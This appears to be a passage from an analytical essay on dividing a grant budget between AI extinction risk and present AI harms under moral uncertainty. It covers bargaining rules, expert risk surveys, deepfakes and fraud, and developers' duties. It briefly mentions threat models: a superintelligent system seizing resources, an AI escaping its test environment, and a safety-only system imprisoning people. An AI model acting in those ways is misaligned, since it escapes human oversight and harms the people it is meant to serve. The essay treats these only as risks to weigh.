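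Dividing the money by credence also works badly if one theory's grants undo another's. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. Half of her money would go to a fertility programme that leads to two births and half to a contraception programme that prevents two, leaving the number of births unchanged. Suppose that, on each theory, giving all the money to the programme it favours is worth 10, giving it all to the other programme is worth −10, and giving it all to malaria nets is worth 3. The split is then worth 10/2 − 10/2 = 0 on both theories, so spending everything on nets would be better on both.

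Kaczmarek and colleagues call their version the Moral Marketplace Theory. Each theory's representative starts with a proportional share. When several contracts would benefit every representative, the Nash solution selects one. The grant-maker might need such a contract if she also had some credence in a theory on which survival is bad. The representatives could agree to fund something they all value, such as preventing a future full of suffering, instead of funding work both for and against survival.

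Some choices are indivisible. In one example, someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires her to push George in front of a trolley to save two people, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. The marketplace can give each theory a lottery ticket instead of money, but then there is a 10% chance that she will push him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer an alternative in which she does whatever the lottery is most likely to select, so she never pushes him.

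If the grant-maker could afford only one large project, either E or P, this alternative would give E all the money, as the parliament's vote did. P would be guaranteed its 35 units only if she could divide the money.

### Results from the Moral Parliament Tool

These bargains are hard to work out by hand when there are more than a few theories and projects. Rethink Priorities built a tool to do the calculations, the Moral Parliament Tool, which was used to test several voting rules in the last section. The tool describes a moral worldview by its attitude to risk and by how much weight it gives to different kinds of beings, to present and future individuals, to creating good things and preventing bad ones, and to values such as pleasure, flourishing and justice. The Kantian worldview, for instance, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, values justice but not pleasure, and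 is strongly risk-averse.

The tool includes 19 invented projects, which differ in whom they benefit, how likely they are to succeed or backfire, and how much good they would do if they succeeded. One of them, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. By default, the fund's potential benefit is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project. It still does poorly when every worldview has equal representation, whether the parliament uses expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining or approval voting.

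Rethink Priorities then made the Cassandra Fund's potential benefit ten times as large. Many more worldviews now favoured it strongly, as did expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but approval voting did not. The change affected Nash bargaining because it raised the fund's value relative to other projects on the same theory. Multiplying all of a theory's values by ten would have had no effect, since Nash bargaining ignores how much is at stake on one theory compared with another.

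In the parliament that Rethink Priorities modelled on the effective altruism movement, Nash bargaining gave similar results to a simpler method in which each worldview spends its own share without making deals. Of all the methods tested, these two divided the money among the most projects.

Rethink Priorities concludes that "the method you use to navigate uncertainty matters a lot", and that choosing a method adds another layer of uncertainty. Its staff found it hard to agree on the numbers for projects and worldviews, which can matter as much as the method. For example, if the Cassandra Fund had a 10% chance of success and no risk of doing harm, about half of the worldviews would rank it first, even if its potential benefit were fairly modest.

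## Extinction risk from AI against present AI harms

So far the grant-maker has worked with invented figures. To apply these rules to a real budget, she needs to know how likely AI is to cause extinction, how much harm it already does, and how much a grant can change either.

### How likely experts think it is

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 result. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers the round that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

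Other estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel of experts in 2026, and from the forecasting site Metaculus, which *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites in an updated version. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collect the views of individual researchers.

| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
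|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, at some time before 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | Mean 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |
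| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction from AI within a decade | Over 10% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Reportedly 70% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | "Doom", which different people define differently | Under 0.01% |

These figures differ partly because they answer different questions. AI Impacts asks about something close to existential risk, which includes more than extinction. A researcher who expected people to survive under permanent AI rule could answer 50% and still think extinction very unlikely. The expert panel's question covered much smaller catastrophes, such as one that killed 11% of people. It also covered sudden extinction, so a consistent forecaster can't give that a higher probability than the figure in the table.

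Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts invited people who had published at leading AI venues, using 19,874 email addresses. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less. The audience at a public event at Harvard had chosen to hear about the subject, and their average answer to a similar question was 50.5% before anyone spoke.

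*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. This lack of exposure may make them too relaxed about the risk, but people who study those ideas closely may have been more worried to begin with.

Nobody can check these estimates against past extinctions. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, called a 10% risk within a decade reasonable but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hubinger presented his figure as a personal view and said the risk from today's models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

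In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that predictions of human extinction from AI are too vague to prove or disprove. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, argues in the same report that an AI system would struggle to produce a lethal virus, because one mistake in the sequence, temperature or order of the steps can ruin the process. His argument is a good reason to doubt that AI could cause extinction with a virus, but it has little bearing on other routes.

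### Harms that AI already does

Even for harms that have already happened, it is hard to tell how much of the damage AI caused. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure, but that total includes plenty of fraud that needed no AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave median forecasts for 2031 of $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference is a rough forecast of the losses that rapid rather than slow progress would add in that one year, in the United States alone.

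Money is a poor measure of many other harms. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists harms including manipulation, misinformation, breaches of private data, discrimination, surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation. On discrimination, she cites a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, which found that an algorithm widely used in American healthcare underestimated how ill Black patients were because it predicted spending on their care instead of their illness. The cost of treatment doesn't capture the complaint of a patient who missed it for this reason. Money is also a poor measure of the harm to a woman whose colleagues have seen a sexual deepfake of her, or to a worker who labels violent images for an AI company under conditions she had no real power to refuse.

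The boundary between E and P is less clear when experts rate all these risks together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds. The five they expected to do the most severe harm within five years included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, but also false information and the centralization of power. They gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Cybercrime at the 2025 rate would cost Americans $100 billion in about five years, so the grant-maker can't tell from these answers how likely extinction is.

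### How the estimate changes the budget

Suppose a grant removes one part in 100,000 of the risk AI poses to the lives of people now alive. If that risk is 10%, the grant lowers it by one in a million, which saves 8,200 lives in expectation and is worth up to £41 million, as in the earlier calculation. If the risk is 3%, the grant is worth up to £12.3 million. At LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%, it saves about eight lives in expectation and is worth up to £41,000.

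If the grant-maker gives every surveyed researcher's opinion equal weight, she should use the mean of their estimates in this calculation, not the median. The mean is 18.3%, which would make the grant worth about £75 million. But that figure includes the risk of disempowerment, which people might survive.

The share of the risk that a grant can remove matters as much as the size of the risk, but none of the estimates in the table covers it. Someone who thinks extinction is almost certain may also think money can do almost nothing to prevent it.

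The estimates also matter to contractualists who compare individual claims. In the earlier example, a bed net lowered a child's risk of death by 1 in 2,000. If the risk of extinction from AI is 10%, a project has to remove a two-hundredth of that risk to benefit each living person as much as the net benefits the child. If the risk is 1%, the project has to remove a twentieth. If it is 0.01%, even removing the whole risk would give each person only a fifth of the child's benefit.

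In the budget example, a unit to E is better than a unit to P by only 3 to 2 on the present-people view. If AI is less dangerous than the grant-maker assumed, or she can do less to make it safer, a unit to E is worth proportionally less on every theory, while the values for P stay the same.

| Effect of a unit on extinction risk | Theories that rank E first | Bargaining split, E–P | Expected choiceworthiness, E and P |
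|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | Total, present-people, heritage and virtue | 65–35 | 251.75 and 2.80 |
| 60% of the original | Total, heritage and virtue | 45–55 | 151.05 and 2.80 |
| 10% of the original | Total | 25–75 | 25.18 and 2.80 |
| 1% of the original | Total | 25–75 | 2.52 and 2.80 |

In the second row, a unit to E is worth 1.8 on the present-people view, so P is now the better option on that view. The grant-maker's credence in that view is 0.20, so the bargaining split moves from 65–35 to 45–55. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness still gives everything to E, because the change is small relative to the stakes on the total view. If she follows that rule, she could disagree with most of the experts in the survey and still make the same grant.

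In the last row, though, the whole budget goes to P under expected choiceworthiness, while E still gets 25 units under bargaining. A grant-maker who wants to guarantee some money for preventing extinction, even if that turns out to be very hard, has a reason to prefer bargaining.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics think that extinction risk from AI and present AI harms compete for attention as well as money. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead. According to an essay in the magazine Undark, warning about a hypothetical threat costs AI companies much less than dealing with the harm their products already do.

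Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

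The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study and showed no clear change in the third. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

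The closest thing to a distraction effect appeared in the second study, where participants who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, the result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the third study did not reproduce it. Participants in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

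*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This goes further than the evidence. The experiments show that a few headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses, but not what happens after years of coverage or what legislators and foundations do when they have to choose.

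The critics' case is stronger when it concerns those choices. A unit the grant-maker gives to E can't also go to P, even if she remains concerned about both. Parliaments have little time for AI bills, and the companies they regulate prefer some duties to others. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A law that covered only catastrophic capabilities would not help victims of deepfakes, and lawmakers might not return to the subject for years.

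### Whether present harms could add up to a catastrophe

The two aims compete less if reducing present harms also reduces existential risk. Ord's *The Precipice* describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing resources for a goal that leaves no room for people. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with her accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an unrecoverable collapse.

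Her main example is an imaginary world in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch everyone. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. AI trading had already made markets unstable, and they now collapse. People no longer trust official information enough to cooperate, and countries busy with their own emergencies can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system has tried to destroy humanity, and each earlier harm seemed survivable when it occurred.

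One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Such connections are a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to think nobody could recover. Her scenario also shows that harms could accumulate in this way, but not how likely this is. She accepts that the model still needs testing, for instance with simulations.

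The hypothesis could still change the budget. Suppose each unit spent on P lowers the risk of extinction 40% as much as a unit spent on E. On the present-people view, P is then worth 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.2 per unit, more than E's 3, and the bargaining split is again 45–55. On the total view, P is worth 401 instead of 1. E still scores higher on expected choiceworthiness, but its score is now 2.4 times P's instead of 90 times. A project on present harms that did three times as much good as the average one would come first even under that rule.

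But 40% is a high estimate for most spending on P. Compensating fraud victims, for example, does little to keep society running. The accumulative hypothesis gives the grant-maker a reason to prefer work on present harms that weaken whole institutions, such as attacks on power grids or the spread of forged evidence.

### What the rules recommend for different decisions

People who ask whether extinction risk or present AI harms should come first may be deciding whether to adopt a measure that serves both aims, how to divide money and staff between them, or whether to wrong somebody now to make humanity safer. The table applies the main rules to each decision, using the earlier joint project on AI testing as the example of a shared measure.

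| Rule | Shared measure that competes with E and P for money | Money for E or P only | Wronging people to lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical priority for survival | All to E | All to E | Do it, however small the gain |
| Expected choiceworthiness | All to E | All to E | Do it if the gain is large enough |
| Favourite theory | All to P | All to P | Don't |
| Favourite option | All to E | All to E, or to P at the lower estimate | Depends on the heritage and virtue view |
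| Variance normalization | All to the joint project | All to E, or to P at the lower estimate | Depends on the heritage and virtue view |
| Moral parliament | A mixture of E and the joint project | All to E, or to P at the lower estimate, unless delegates make a deal | Probably don't, in return for more money for E |
| Nash bargaining | 56 to 100 units to the joint project, the rest to E | 65–35, or 45–55 at the lower estimate | Don't, and give E more money |

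The "lower estimate" is the one on which a unit to E does 60% as much as in the original example.

Some measures address both extinction risk and present harms, such as outside audits and incident reporting. An auditor can check before a system's release whether it would help someone make a pathogen and whether it rejects job applicants because of their race. A public register of incidents can include both a system that escaped its test environment and a fraud that cost someone her savings. Kasirzadeh recommends that bodies overseeing different sectors share data on such incidents, as financial regulators do to spot dangers to the whole financial system, and that a central authority monitor the most advanced AI.

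If a law requires these measures and takes nothing from other work on E or P, every theory in the example supports them, and so does every rule. The rules give different results only when the shared measures take resources from other work. For example, an audit team with limited hours has less time for pathogens if it also examines hiring decisions. Expected choiceworthiness then favours specialising in catastrophic dangers, while bargaining favours the broader audit.

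The grant-maker's estimate of how much E can achieve may affect how she divides the money more than her choice among several of the rules does. If that estimate falls by 40%, the favourite option, variance normalization and a parliamentary vote without deals all move the whole budget from E to P.

### Acts that would wrong people now

The hardest cases are proposals to make humanity safer by doing something that would normally be a grave wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2023 that countries that break limits on computing power should face having their data centres "destroyed by air strike", as International Business Times reports. An air strike could kill technicians and guards who had no say in what their government was building. Reading everyone's private messages to find people who misuse AI would kill nobody, but it would violate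 the rights of far more people.

Suppose such an act would lower the risk of extinction as much as ten more units for E. On the total view that is worth 10,000, on the present-people view 30, on the heritage and virtue view 40, and on deontology 10. Deontology also counts the act as a wrong worth −5,000. Expected choiceworthiness adds these up as

0.25 × 10,000 + 0.20 × 30 + 0.20 × 40 + 0.35 × (10 − 5,000) = 767.5

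The total is positive, so anyone following the rule should carry out the act. If the act lowered the risk only 60% as much, the total would be about −240 and the act would be wrong under the rule. Whether someone thinks an air strike is justified could therefore depend on her guess about the danger of AI. Since respected researchers' guesses range from under 0.01% to near certainty, that dependence is a good reason to distrust the rule in such cases, or at least anyone who applies it alone.

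The favourite-theory rule forbids the act because the theory the grant-maker finds most probable forbids it. The favourite-option rule's verdict depends on the heritage and virtue view. If a decent person would refuse, theories that together have 0.55 of her credence oppose the act; otherwise, theories that together have 0.65 support it.

The answer is more surprising under bargaining. The deontologists care far more about preventing the wrong than about money, so they give up the money in exchange for preventing it, much as the theories traded over killing and donating in Jenny's case. With these numbers, the Nash solution is to refrain from the act, which protects the rights of people now alive, and to give all 100 units to E, which leaves nothing for the fraud victims. The solution is the same whether the alternative to a deal is the lottery or each theory's worst option.

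This seems unfair, since the delegates for E gain 35 units just because they can threaten a wrongful act. If the grant-maker would never order the act, she should leave it off the list of options, and the split goes back to 65–35. Someone who keeps it on the list should at least ask whether the act would make people safer. Mass surveillance, for example, is one of the harms that Kasirzadeh thinks could weaken society until it collapses.

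### What AI developers owe

AI developers differ from the grant-maker because they may be creating the danger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If he is right, developers have not only the duty to rescue people but also the stricter duty not to endanger them without their consent.

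A project that added one percentage point to the risk that everyone now alive will die would cause 82 million deaths in expectation. Even adding 0.01 points would cause 820,000. A company could not make up for this by giving generously to safety research elsewhere, just as paying for a hospital does not entitle a factory owner to poison a river.

Developers often reply that rivals would build the same systems less carefully. If a careful company's participation lowers everyone's risk, even a contractualist could accept it, since each person's prospects improve. But the company has to show that its presence slows or improves the race rather than speeding it up, and it has an obvious interest in believing this. The reply also does not justify recklessness in the company's own work.

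Another defence is that people accept the risk in return for the benefits of AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster economic growth. But no planner has asked the people exposed to the risk. In September 2026, the polling firm Public First surveyed over 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico. According to a Ukrainian news report, Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, between 45% and 51% of people in each country wanted a pause in developing more powerful AI, and between 31% and 40% wanted development to continue. Developers therefore did not have majority support for continuing in any of the six countries, and even a majority would not mean that everyone had consented.

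The same duty covers present harms. A company that releases a tool for making sexual deepfakes wrongs the people whose faces appear in them, whatever it does to prevent extinction. While E and P are ways of helping for the grant-maker, they are largely ways of not doing harm for a developer, which can often comply with both by releasing fewer systems or testing them for longer. It has to choose which comes first mainly when its safety staff can't do everything at once.

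### A system that only has to prevent catastrophe

Developers may also have to choose a goal for the first AI system powerful enough to protect or endanger everyone. They could design it only to avoid catastrophe, or also to help people, such as by curing diseases and detecting fraud. The narrower goal might be easier to specify and test, and rival countries might agree on it more easily.

Suppose that the narrower aim would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but that a system designed to help as well would save 5 million lives a year. On the present-people view, a one-point cut is worth 82 million lives, so it would justify delaying that help for about 16 years. The total view would probably justify a much longer delay, and lexical priority for survival would justify an unlimited one. If the narrower aim lowered the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the present-people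 view would justify a delay of about two months.

Deontologists could also accept a delay, since they usually regard helping as a duty with limits. But they could not accept preventing catastrophe as the only aim, because a system might keep humanity alive very reliably by imprisoning anyone who looked dangerous. They would insist that the system also respect people's rights from the start, even if benefits are delayed.

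Supporters of these theories might therefore agree on a system that prevents catastrophe without wronging people, and on a date or a test after which it must start to help them. Agreement would be easier if developers could widen the system's aims later. If they couldn't, a design meant only to get humanity through a dangerous decade might determine how people lived for much longer, and humanity could lose more than 5 million lives a year in exchange for the 1% improvement in its chances of survival.
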